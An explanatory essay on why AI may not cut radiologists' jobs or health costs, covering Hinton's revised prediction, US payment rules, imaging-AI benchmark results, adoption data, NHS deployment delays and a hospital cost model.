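# Why AI may not lower costs in radiology and health services

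## The prediction, and the steps between a capable tool and a cheaper service

Radiologists are the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who helped to develop the neural networks behind today's AI, told a machine-learning conference that people should stop training radiologists. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, Matt Robinson's article in Chicago Booth Review, quotes Hinton as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, would do better than radiologists within five years. Hinton then added a hedge that most retellings omit, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." By 2026, ten years later, the United States had about 10% more active radiologists than in 2016 and still didn't have enough, according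 to the economist Christoph Herpfer in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that nobody on stage objected and that the argument seemed compelling at the time. He now distinguishes two claims in it. Hinton predicted that software would do the diagnostic task without human help, which was within his expertise. Hinton also recommended a workforce policy, which depended on much that he had no special knowledge of. The length of the training makes the recommendation much riskier than the prediction. An American radiologist spends four years in medical school, one in general medicine, four in a radiology residency and one or two in a fellowship, as a radiology resident explained in The New Republic in 2024. A student who entered medical school in 2016 would finish in 2026 or 2027.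 Anyone who took the advice was therefore relying on a forecast of the technology a decade out, and if that forecast is wrong, a medical system needs most of another decade to replace the missing doctors.

Hinton repeated the forecast, with its hedge, to Mukherjee (2017) in *AI versus MD*, adding that he had said the same at a hospital and that it "did not go down too well". In 2023, according to the resident in The New Republic, he moved the date at which AI would match radiologists to another 10 or 15 years away. In May 2025 he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, according to *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

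The fullest account is a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), in which Hinton calls his forecast a bad one. He says health care is "elastic", meaning that people use more of it when it gets cheaper or easier to provide. AI helps radiologists interpret scans faster and for less money, which leads to more scans rather than the fewer radiologists he had expected. He also knew too little about the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student, a doctor with a physics PhD who did not much like people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton still expects AI to do nearly all of that interpretation eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky cases and otherwise busy with things like discussing treatment. He said he did not know for sure whether there will be fewer radiologists than today.

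Hinton still holds his claim about the task, but with a later date, and he has dropped his claim about the workforce. The resident in The New Republic complains that defeatist predictions can always be updated, however often they fail. That complaint is fair about the dates, but the point about elastic demand is a new economic claim that can be tested against evidence on scans, jobs and prices.

### How a hospital or clinic produces a scan

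A scan starts with an order from a doctor, say an emergency physician who suspects a broken hip. A radiologic technologist positions the patient and runs the scanner. A radiologist then reads, or interprets, the images, checks the findings against the patient's history, decides how urgent they are, and signs a report that goes back to the doctor who ordered the scan.

Technologists are also scarce. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, counts about 2,920 of them in the San Francisco Bay Area, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of that size would normally have. Jones runs workforce programmes at a large hospital employer there and has a training scheme to promote, though the figures come from an outside labour-market database. A tool that interprets images does not ease this shortage, and where scanners sit idle because no one is available to run them,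 faster reading will not produce more scans.

In the United States the bill for all this has two parts, defined in *Billing Radiology Services Professional and Technical Components* (2024) by Noridian, a contractor that processes claims for Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some disabled people. The professional component pays for the doctor's interpretation of the scan and the related overheads and malpractice cover. The technical component pays for everything else, including the technologist, the scanner, the building and the administration. Software that interpreted every scan for free could therefore remove, at most, the professional component.

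Who receives the money depends on where the patient is. The rules are in CMS's *Medicare Claims Processing Manual* (2025), CMS being the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare. The professional component follows the doctor into every setting, and the interpretation it pays for has to include a written report. The technical component varies:

- In a doctor's office or a free-standing imaging centre, Medicare pays it as a separate fee.
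- For a hospital outpatient, Medicare pays the hospital under a different fee system.
- For most hospital inpatients, Medicare folds it into the payment that it has fixed in advance for the stay.

An extra CT scan therefore brings in income for an imaging centre, but it is usually just an expense for a hospital if the patient is an inpatient there.

### How the payer sets the amount

Paying separately for each visit, scan or procedure is called fee-for-service. The main alternative is capitation, in which an insurer or a government pays a provider a fixed sum per patient per month or year, whatever care the patient needs. A fee-for-service provider that completes scans faster can bill for more of them, while a provider on capitation gains nothing from extra scans but keeps whatever it saves on each one. The payer doesn't automatically pay less in either case, because the fee or fixed sum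 stays the same until somebody changes it.

Medicare works out its fees for doctors in relative value units, or RVUs. Each service carries three RVU figures, one for the clinician's work, one for the expense of running a practice and one for liability insurance, and services that take more time or cost more to provide carry higher ones, as KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians* explains. The formula appears in MedPAC's *Physician and other health professional payment system* (2022), a primer from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Leaving aside some later policy adjustments, it is:

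payment = (work RVU × work index + practice RVU × practice index + liability RVU × liability index) × conversion factor

The indices adjust for local costs, and the conversion factor turns the total into dollars. In an invented example, a reading carries 1.5 RVUs in all, every index is 1, and the conversion factor is $30, so Medicare pays $45. If software halves the time the reading takes, Medicare still pays $45. The fee falls only when CMS lowers the RVUs or the conversion factor, and until then the radiologist or the radiologist's employer keeps the savings.

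Private plans that cover Medicare patients, some state Medicaid programmes (public insurance for people on low incomes) and other commercial insurers often base their own rates on Medicare's payment schedule, according to *Fixing Medicare Physician Payments* by CRFB, a group that campaigns on the federal budget.

The invented example also shows why "cheaper" is ambiguous. Cost is what it takes to produce a service, price is what someone pays for one unit of it, and spending is price multiplied by volume. Halving the reading time lowered the hospital's cost per reading but left the price at $45. If the radiologist uses the free time to go from 100 readings a day to 120, the insurer's daily spending on them rises from $4,500 to $5,400, even though each reading costs the hospital less to produce.

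Prices and costs in American health care diverge widely even without AI. *The Prices That Commercial Health Insurers and Medicare Pay* (2022), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), breaks down the growth of spending on hospitals and doctors. Commercial insurers' spending per person grew by 3.2% a year from 2013 to 2018. Prices accounted for 2.7 points of that, and greater use of care for only about half a point. Medicare's prices, which are set by law and regulation, rose by 1.3% a year. CBO also found that commercial insurers pay hospitals far more than the hospitals' costs. These figures cover all hospital and physician services, so they cannot show what happened to imaging in particular, but they make it hard to assume that a hospital will charge less when its costs fall.

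### From "AI will be involved" to fewer jobs or lower prices

People who expect AI to transform health care often point to its size and payroll. Eric Larsen, who advises health-care companies for an investment firm, argued on KFF's podcast *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* that American health care is more open to disruption by AI than any other industry. He said it makes up 18.3% of the economy and employs more labour for its size than any other sector. In *AI Has the Potential to Lower Healthcare Spending. Will it?*, Caroline Pearson (2026) cites a 2023 estimate from the National Bureau of Economic Research that AI could save $200 billion to $360 billion a year.

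A large wage bill and a capable tool make savings possible. For AI to reduce jobs in radiology or lower the bill, five more things have to happen, and each can fail even if the one before it succeeds.

1. The tool does the task. A radiology department can be full of AI that answers narrow questions, such as whether a chest scan shows a nodule, and still need a person to interpret the whole image.
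2. Hospitals and clinics use it. A tool that performs well in studies may find no buyer, or may go unopened because it sits outside the software in which radiologists work.
3. Using it saves paid labour. A hospital can run the tool on every scan and save no hours at all if a radiologist still has to check each result as carefully as before.
4. More work does not absorb the saving. The hours that the tool frees can go into additional scans, or into the rest of the radiologist's job, and the payroll stays as it was.
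5. The payer's price falls. A hospital that now does the same work with fewer paid hours can go on charging what it charged before.

Pearson, who writes for PHTI, an institute that evaluates health technology, complicates the third step by noting that a tool might cost more than it saves. If a hospital system pays $12 million for a tool that saves $10 million in labour, it is $2 million worse off.

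Jobs and prices depend on the listed steps in somewhat different ways. A hospital can cut staff at the fourth step and keep the savings, so employment falls but payers are charged the same. Prices can also fall while employment holds steady, which is roughly the case that Hinton now describes. For example, if AI cuts the radiologist's time per scan by a quarter and the number of scans rises by a third, total hours of work stay the same (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). Similarly, a price cut of a quarter lowers total spending only if volume grows by less than a third.

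Hinton's version leaves out who pays for scans. In most markets, people buy more because the price falls, but an insured patient pays only part of the price of a scan and the doctor who orders it pays none. If faster reading leads to more scans, the cause is probably something else, such as shorter waiting lists or imaging centres that earn a fee for each extra patient and now have room for more. The number of scans could then rise without any fall in price, which would be worse for whoever pays than the case Hinton has in mind.

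Pearson worries most about the fifth step. Her institute has assessed more than 60 digital technologies for chronic conditions and found that efficiency gains do not automatically lower costs. She argues that payers would have to cut what they pay providers as the work gets cheaper, which she ranks among the hardest changes to make in the industry. These technologies were not imaging tools, so the finding applies to radiology only by analogy, but the $45 example involves the same mechanism, in which the fee stays the same while the work decreases.

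A step that fails today may still succeed later, so radiologists' success so far is weaker evidence about other jobs than Gans suggests. He argues that because radiologists had the job most plainly exposed to AI and are thriving, people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. But he also reports that most radiology models look for a single finding in a single type of image. The profession has therefore spent a decade facing mostly tools that stop at the first step, which doesn't show how it would fare against software that interpreted the whole scan. Herpfer's reassurance is also conditional, since he expects the job to last until AI can do all of its tasks. Many of the later obstacles are rules and prices that people chose, which better software would not change. Congress or CMS, for example, could change what Medicare pays for a reading without any advance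 in the technology.

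## What AI can read, and how much of a radiologist's work that is

Most radiology software still looks for a single finding, like the tools Gans describes, but two broader kinds now exist. One checks a particular type of scan for a hundred or more conditions. The other takes in many kinds of images and writes about them, up to a full draft report. Studies have compared all three kinds with radiologists, and the results get weaker as the software gets broader.

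The usual measure of how well a model reads scans is the AUC, or area under the curve. If each pair of scans has one from a patient with the disease and one from a patient without it, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model scores the sick patient's scan as more suspicious. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC doesn't determine how suspicious a scan must be before the software flags it. A hospital has to choose that threshold, which trades off sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software flags, against specificity, the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag.

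### Detectors for a single finding

SCARLET-1, a study of prostate cancer detection on MRI published in *Radiology* in October 2026, is a good recent test. The researchers trained a model on 18,471 scans, then ran it on existing scans of 1,974 men from three outside groups and compared its results with radiologists' readings (Hall, 2026, *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*). The model's AUC was 0.86 in the group from ordinary diagnosis, and 0.84 and 0.89 in the two groups from screening. The researchers conclude that the model performs about as well as standard radiology readings, but don't claim that it does better.

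The results depended heavily on the threshold, however. At a setting meant to limit false alarms, the model found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists in one screening group but more than doubled the number of unnecessary biopsies. In the other group, it cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19% and found about as many significant cancers. A health service that bought this software based on its AUC could pay for more biopsies or fewer, depending on its patients.

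### Models that check one kind of scan for many conditions

Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, estimates that building a separate detector takes about two years per disease, largely because doctors have to label the training images by hand. In September 2026, the institute and a university hospital in Zhejiang published RADAR, a model that avoids this labelling, in *Science*. It looks for 146 conditions across 18 structures on contrast-enhanced abdominal CT scans. According to the team's abstract, the model learned from more than 400,000 such scans and the reports radiologists had already written about them.

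The main difficulty was that a small lesion gets lost in hundreds of images of mostly normal tissue. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, explains that the engineers found a solution by watching radiologists work through the abdomen one organ at a time. RADAR separates the organs, then matches each one to the sentences about it in the report. To check for a condition, it compares the organ with two descriptions, one with the condition present and one with it absent.

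*首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), gives results for RADAR, a general-purpose medical imaging model. Its average AUC was 0.913 over nearly 40,000 real examinations. The team also gave scans of 300 patients to RADAR and to 26 radiologists, 11 of them senior, from 14 institutions. RADAR's average performance was better than that of 23 radiologists, and the three who did slightly better than RADAR were all senior.

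That is a much stronger result than anything Hinton could have pointed to in 2016, and it weakens the argument that AI only answers narrow questions, but it covers only one body region and one scanning technique. Attempting more diagnoses also seems to reduce accuracy in some settings. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* reports that Merlin, another abdominal CT model, attempted 692 diagnostic codes. When choosing between two scans, it picked the right one a little over 81% of the time. On a subset of 102 codes, it reached 90%. Diagnostic codes and visible findings are different targets, so Merlin's 81% and RADAR's 0.913 can't be used to rank the two models.

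### General models, and models that draft reports

Several companies now build software that drafts the radiologist's report. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), from the company Harrison.ai, describes the most detailed public test. The company's model reads X-rays of most parts of the body, including mammograms, and can use the patient's history and earlier images. The company isn't allowed to see real papers from the British radiologists' fellowship examination, the FRCR, so it built 16 mock ones. Each had 25 abnormal X-rays worth up to five marks apiece, and another language model marked the answers. The best version of Harrison.Rad passed 10 of the 16 papers.

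GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and the other general-purpose models passed none, but the test setup put them at a disadvantage that had little to do with radiology. The company turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning and cut Claude's answers off at 100 tokens, which is well under a hundred words. On multiple-choice questions about diagnosis, where length matters less, GPT-5.4 scored 77.6% and Harrison.Rad scored 82.0%, while guessing would average 25%.

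Mock exams don't show whether a doctor would accept the draft. In a 2025 evaluation by the Mass General Brigham hospital group and the American College of Radiology, which Mall and colleagues also report, reviewers called the previous Harrison model's drafts clinically acceptable in 65.4% of ratings. Radiologists' own reports got only 79.6%, which is a better target for the software than 100%. Another company, Aidoc, has an investigational product that drafts full reports for CT scans and chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) gives early results for radiologists working with these drafts, but they don't show how good the drafts are alone.

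The hardest current test for general-purpose models is probably RadLE 2.0 ("Radiology's Last Exam"), from a laboratory at Ashoka University in India. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the laboratory gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists, and asked for a diagnosis and a confidence rating for each case. A confident right answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

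The gap nearly disappears when only accuracy is counted, with Gemini 3 Pro almost level with the radiologists. The scores differ more because they also penalize confident mistakes. For example, if a fully confident answer gains ten points when right and loses ten when wrong, a reader who is certain about all 200 cases and gets 60% right gains 1,200 points, loses 800 and ends on 400. A reader who gets the same number right but says "I don't know" on half of the rest, for no points, loses only 400 and ends on 800. Many of the models behave like the first reader. A department could not safely let such a model decide which scans need a human, because its confidence is a poor guide to when it is wrong.

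These scores are also going out of date quickly. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) reported that radiologists scored 83% and GPT-5 about 30% on the first version of the exam, which had 50 difficult cases. Within three months, Gemini 3 Pro had outscored the trainee radiologists. The leading companies have released newer models since RadLE 2.0 ran, so the remaining gap in accuracy is a risky basis for arguing that radiologists will keep their jobs.

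### Why a test score can overstate performance in a clinic

A score measures how a model performed on a particular set of scans. Several things change when the model reads the scans that arrive in routine practice.

Researchers test AI on scans whose correct answer they know, so they tend to leave out ambiguous cases and failed images, which are a real part of a radiologist's job. The choice of cases can also make the software look worse than it is. The first RadLE set consisted of challenging cases, and a model that fails on those might still do well on an ordinary wrist fracture.

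Test sets also tend to contain a far higher proportion of sick patients than a clinic sees, which can hide how poorly a model handles normal X-rays. One version of Harrison.ai's model passed 62.5% of mock FRCR papers in which every X-ray was abnormal, but only 15.7% of those in an older format, where about half are normal. The older format has a stricter pass mark, 54 out of 60, so the two rates are not directly comparable. But Mall and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the model's tendency to write detailed descriptions, which loses marks when there is nothing to describe.

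The share of sick patients, or prevalence, matters even if the software behaves in exactly the same way on every scan. Take a detector with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, and run it on 10,000 scans, of which 1% show the disease:

- 100 patients have the disease, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 patients don't have it, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 495.
- Of the 590 alarms, 495 are false, or about 84%.

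In a test set where half the patients are sick, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. That share is lower when far more of the patients are healthy, because there are more people it can flag by mistake.

GRAPE, a stomach-cancer detector for CT scans, has a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, according to the South China Morning Post, whose owner, Alibaba, helped to develop it. If 1% of the people scanned had stomach cancer, GRAPE would flag about 85 people with the disease and 317 without it in every 10,000 scans. If only one person in a thousand had it, about 97% of the alarms would be false. Each false alarm can lead to an endoscopy, the invasive and fairly expensive procedure needed to confirm the diagnosis.

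In the 95% example, the software raises no alarm on 9,410 scans, and only five of those patients have the disease. A hospital might therefore save more reading time with software that picks out normal scans than with software that finds disease, provided it can accept missing those five cases.

RADAR performed almost as well at other hospitals as at its own. According to 新智元, its average AUC was about 0.895 at eight outside centres and 0.904 on 27,267 emergency scans, compared with 0.913 at its home hospital. But an average can hide large differences between sites. Yesil (2026), *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, reports that the prostate model in SCARLET-1 had an AUC of 0.90 or more at 32% of 25 sites and below 0.80 at 28%. Patients' age, ethnicity and baseline risk made little difference. Image quality mattered much more, with an AUC of 0.88 on good scans and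 0.78 on poor ones.

So this model seems to handle unfamiliar populations somewhat better than feared, but unfamiliar scanners and technique still look like a problem. AI may therefore help less than hoped where specialists are scarce, if those places also have older machines and overstretched technologists. A hospital buying the software can't tell from the published average whether it will work well there. The SCARLET-1 researchers recommend that each site test the software on its own patients and keep monitoring it. Any estimate of savings should include the staff time this takes.

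Finally, many tests leave out information that radiologists normally have. The meaning of a shadow on the lung can depend on whether the patient has a fever or had the same shadow three years ago. The Paper's report on RADAR notes that real diagnosis also draws on symptoms, medical history and laboratory results. Withholding these handicaps the radiologists in the comparison too, so beating 23 of 26 of them on images alone does not show that an AI would beat them at their usual work. Models such as Harrison.Rad that accept history and earlier scans may close this gap, but only tests that include that material can show whether they do.

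Software that outperforms radiologists even in a fair test can't necessarily replace them. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that detects 95% of lung nodules when radiologists detect 90%. Radiologists would still catch some of the 5% that the tool misses, because people and software make different mistakes. Without a radiologist, those nodules would be missed. A hospital short of radiologists might decide differently from a rich one whether finding them is worth the cost of a second look.

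### How much of the job is reading

Radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images in the Vancouver Workload Utilization Evaluation Study of 2013, which is the source people usually cite. In this time-and-motion study, observers followed radiologists at work and recorded how long they spent on each activity.

The 36% figure is thirteen years old and comes from one Canadian city. The number of scans per radiologist has since risen in many places, which could have pushed the share up. The figure is also an average across very different jobs. The share would have been close to 100% for Hinton's former student and for many radiologists who read remotely for other hospitals, but far below 36% for a radiologist who spends the day guiding needles into tumours.

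The figure shows that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job, and people often quote it as evidence that AI can't replace radiologists. It is weaker evidence that AI can't reduce their number. If software did all the reading and nobody had to check it, about 6.4 radiologists could do the work of ten. The reduction is much smaller when a doctor stays involved. In the RADAR study, radiologists with AI prompts spent 30.7% less time on each scan. If that held for everything they read, it would free about 11% of the working day (0.307 × 0.36), or a little under an hour.

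Some scans also take much longer to read than others. A CT scan of the abdomen can take a radiologist as long as 20 minutes, according to NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026), and the head of radiology at the hospital that helped to build RADAR told 新智元 that even a senior doctor needs 20 to 30 minutes. A plain X-ray usually takes far less. Software that handles simple X-rays could therefore take over a large share of a department's scans while saving much less of its radiologists' working time.

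As for the rest of the job, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, set out what two radiologists and an imaging executive expect the work to look like in 2035. They disagree about how many radiologists there will be, but their descriptions give a good idea of which tasks lie outside reading. AI has reached some of these and barely touched others:

- **Deciding what to read next.** AI has begun to do this. Software already reorders the queue so that urgent scans come up first.
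- **Writing and checking reports.** AI has begun to do both. Besides the drafting tools, a general-purpose model found errors in the text of reports almost ten times faster than radiologists and caught more of them, according to Yesil (2026), in *AI Spotters Catch Radiology Text Errors in Seconds*.
- **Ultrasound and needle procedures.** Agten regards these as protected, since the software cannot physically hold a probe or guide a needle.
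- **Meetings with other doctors, and talking to patients.** A model can help to prepare for these, but all three authors leave the conversations themselves to radiologists. Korchi and Beger expect them to take up more of the day.
- **Teaching trainees.** This stays with radiologists too, and AI may make it harder. Trainees who read fewer routine scans get less of the practice through which radiologists have traditionally learned.

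AI has also given radiologists the new task of supervising it. Nina Kottler, a radiologist who oversees AI at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that she would track how often each radiologist agrees with the software. If someone accepts its answer 99% of the time when it is right only 95% of the time, she talks to them. Beger and colleagues report that most radiology departments don't have the staff or systems to keep checking their AI tools properly, so much of this work isn't getting done. A department that started doing it would use up some of the hours the tools had saved.

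## From regulatory clearance to routine use

A department gains or loses those hours only if it uses AI on its patients' scans. Figures for how common that is range from 90% of American health systems to about one in 1,900 insured patients. Both can be right, because "adoption" may refer to the devices regulators have cleared, the hospitals that have installed them, the clinicians who use them, or the patients whose scans they process.

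### Devices, hospitals, clinicians and scans

Companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a medical device in the US. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had more than 1,400 entries in March 2026, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, and 1,614 by September. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA authorised 335 of these devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and 75% of those it authorised in the first half of 2026 are for radiology.

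About 97% of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not that patients do better. Of 691 devices in a review that IntuitionLabs cites, only 1.6% came with data from a randomised trial. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) give their count in their paper's title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Clearance is therefore weak evidence that a tool will help a hospital's own patients, and it doesn't show whether other hospitals have bought it.

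The highest figure for hospitals comes from a survey of 43 health systems by Eric Poon of Duke Health and colleagues, in which 90% had at least partly deployed AI for imaging, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI use case all health systems are adopting*. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* reports a market research poll of 120 systems, in which 75% used at least one AI application of any kind, up from 59% in 2025. Any system with imaging AI should also count in the second survey, yet its figure is lower, so the smaller sample probably leaned towards large or enthusiastic systems. A hospital could also count as having "partly deployed" imaging AI with only one tool in its emergency department.

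Clinicians have adopted AI less widely than hospitals have. Around 30% of American radiologists used it routinely in 2025, according to Issue Number One, a student publication at the City University of New York's journalism school. Use is higher in mammography. RT Medical's *What radiologists expected from AI, and what they report* says that half of the 215 breast radiologists surveyed by Joud Almogati and colleagues were using an FDA-cleared tool to detect cancer, although they rated the benefit well below what they had expected.

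The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports a much larger figure from the association's 2026 survey, in which 81% of American physicians used AI. This is weak evidence of AI use in imaging, because the most common uses were summarising medical research and writing notes, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*.

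In 2023, when the FDA had cleared more than 500 AI devices, Wu and colleagues examined American insurance claims for AI services. Only two of the devices, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 paid claims over four years, as Jain, Cheatham and colleagues (2024) report in *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets*.

*AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of this kind, examined the insurance claims of 16 million adults from 2018 to 2023. Doctors had billed for AI in the care of 8,272 of them, or about one in 1,900. Billed uses rose from 335 in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023. About three quarters were of one kind of software, which estimates from a CT scan how much a narrowed heart artery restricts blood flow.

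Medicare patients are receiving more AI services, but the numbers are still small. Morton's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims* reports that radiologists billed Medicare for 1,507 AI services in 2018 and 53,586 in 2023. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* counts claims from all doctors and finds 157,956 in 2023. That total includes eye examinations and electrocardiograms, and a Mayo Clinic trial may have inflated it. Even in Minnesota, which had by far the highest rate, just under 1.3% of Medicare patients received any AI service that year.

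Claims data, however, include only tools that have their own billing code. They leave out software that is built into a scanner or that a hospital installs without billing for it, so a health system can run AI on thousands of scans a week without appearing in these studies. The data also end in 2023.

A more direct figure comes from England, where AI was supporting one in three chest X-rays by July 2026, across 64 hospital trusts, according to Civil Service World's *Healing "pilotitis"* (2026). Reaching that share took three years. The share is large, but it covers only one type of scan and doesn't show how often the software changed what a radiologist wrote.

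### Installing a tool

The English programme began in July 2023, when the National Health Service (NHS) offered £21 million for AI in chest imaging, including lung cancer detection. The money was for 12 regional imaging networks covering 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, the organisations that run its general hospitals, at an average of about £320,000 per trust. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) studied ten of the networks through 51 interviews, 166 documents, and observation of 57 meetings and other activities. One of the other two networks was having too much difficulty with its installation to take part, so the study may understate the problems.

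The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the software in December. The three networks that the researchers followed most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, so they were already four to ten months late before they could start connecting the software. The first trusts began using it in May 2024. It was running in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025.

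Much of the delay came from the purchasing process. Each network received between four and nine bids, which a panel of radiologists, radiographers, IT specialists and others had to score. Some panel members said they didn't know enough about AI to tell the bids apart, and the suppliers had sent more technical documentation than people with full clinical workloads could get through. Only two of the sixteen suppliers that bid won contracts, and every network then had to deal with queries from the rest, ranging from requests for feedback to accusations of bias and legal challenges. The networks also had no authority to sign contracts on behalf of their trusts, and resolving this took several more weeks.

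Cost is also an obstacle. SIIM (2026), a society for imaging software specialists, helped to survey 93 American hospital imaging managers, who named cost more often than any other barrier, at 29%. A technologist interviewed for *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a case study of a Swedish hospital, spoke of "millions, of course, for licenses and hardware", presumably in kronor. According to Jain and colleagues, such sums are hard to find in the United States because hospital IT budgets already have to cover patient-record systems, hardware, cybersecurity and salaries, and a tool that no insurer pays for separately competes with all of these. Many hospitals therefore run pilots that never lead to full installation.

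The next step is the security and safety review. The NHS suppliers had already shown that they met national rules on medical devices, data protection and cybersecurity in order to bid. Each trust still had to assess the risks to patients' data and safety locally, and had its own way of doing so. The Swedish staff said that projects stop at the IT department. In the SIIM survey, 79% of managers said that imaging directors were the main champions of AI purchases. Imaging directors can't usually order the IT department to put a project first, which may be part of the problem.

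The software then has to connect to the image archive (PACS) and the radiology information system, which handles orders and reports. Otherwise, many radiologists won't open it. Ramsay and colleagues heard that suppliers' connection plans didn't match the local systems, even though the networks had described those systems in their specifications. Panel members would have liked to see each tool working with their own hospital's software before choosing, which might have brought some of the delay forward to a stage when problems were cheaper to fix.

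Local testing matters because performance can vary so much between sites, as it did for the prostate model in SCARLET-1. Testing takes staff time and a set of past scans with known correct answers. *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (The Pew Charitable Trusts, 2025) draws on a 2022 survey of 491 American hospital leaders, radiologists and IT staff. In that survey, 44% were using imaging AI for clinical purposes, but their approaches to assessing and monitoring it varied widely.

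Training mainly takes staff time, and the NHS trusts had little to spare. They bought AI because they were short of staff, but the shortage also slowed installation, especially over the winter. AI may therefore not relieve the most overstretched departments first, because they have the least time to install it.

The staff also had to learn to look at the software's answer only after making their own assessment of the scan, as the programme's rules required. The software could still move urgent scans up the queue, but it couldn't shorten the reading itself. The government has since allocated £20 million to extend chest X-ray AI to every English trust by 2029, again as a secondary check, according to Good News For The UK's *Government invests £20m to roll out AI for NHS chest X-ray analysis* (2026). So even if every trust adopts the software on those terms, it may not save any reading time.

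### Monitoring, and the accreditation programme

The work continues after the software goes live, partly because the software changes. The FDA now lets a company specify some future updates when it first applies, and then make them without a new application each time. IntuitionLabs reports that about a tenth of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan. Patients probably benefit from getting improvements sooner, but a hospital that tested one version may be running another a year later. Scanners and patients change too, so someone has to keep comparing the software's results with what radiologists and later tests find.

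The American College of Radiology, the main professional body for US radiologists, has started to set out what routine use of AI involves. In May 2026 its council approved a standard for imaging AI that the college had written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, according to The ICE Community, a site for people who maintain medical equipment. The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that practices can use to monitor how their tools perform.

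In December 2026 the college launched what it describes as the world's first accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. Assessors will examine a facility's governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, and the facility will have to keep an inventory of the AI it runs (Imaging Technology News, *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program*, 2026). Much the same steps delayed the NHS trusts.

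The programme starts with ten pilot sites in early 2027, so accreditation won't affect many hospitals for some time. It could then raise or lower costs. A department with no AI specialist would have a list to follow instead of inventing its own process, but it would also have to do and document work that many departments currently skip.

### What a vendor's return-on-investment figure leaves out

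Few studies put a price on any of this. A useful exception is Idoko, Paudel and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, who modelled the cost of a tool that looks for blocked brain arteries on the CT scans of stroke patients. They assumed that a hospital in Calgary builds the software and runs it itself. The figures are illustrative, and rest partly on one radiologist's estimates of how long each task takes, but they show which costs matter:

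| Item | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Staff time to develop and test the model, once | 29,827 |
| Cloud computing, per year | 96,610 |
| One engineer to maintain and monitor it, per year | 91,728 |
| Saving per patient, out of about 12,100 | 54.65 |

Running the tool for a year costs about six times as much as developing it. With 5,000 patients a year, it saves C$273,250 against first-year costs of C$218,166, a return on investment of about 25%. The hospital breaks even after 3,992 patients, or nearly ten months.

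If the hospital counted only the development cost, the same tool would appear to pay for itself in under six weeks. Commercial figures often omit similar costs. Idoko and colleagues quote Rayscape, a radiology AI company, which says that many vendors count only the cost of deploying the algorithm and leave out the hospital's wider investment. Rayscape has an interest in criticising its competitors, but the complaint is plausible. A vendor knows its own licence fee but not how many hours a particular hospital's IT staff, radiologists and lawyers will spend, and those hours come out of other budgets. It also has little reason to look for costs that make its product less attractive.

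Some of the Calgary model's assumptions favor the software. The model leaves out the cost of connecting the software to the hospital's systems and training staff. It also assumes 5,000 patients a year, which is roughly how many people have a stroke in Alberta and far more than most hospitals treat. A hospital with 1,000 patients would save C$54,650 a year and spend C$188,338 on running costs alone. In the model's pessimistic case, where the software saves less time, the tool doesn't pay for itself within five years even with 5,000 patients. The savings are in staff time, which the hospital may keep paying for.

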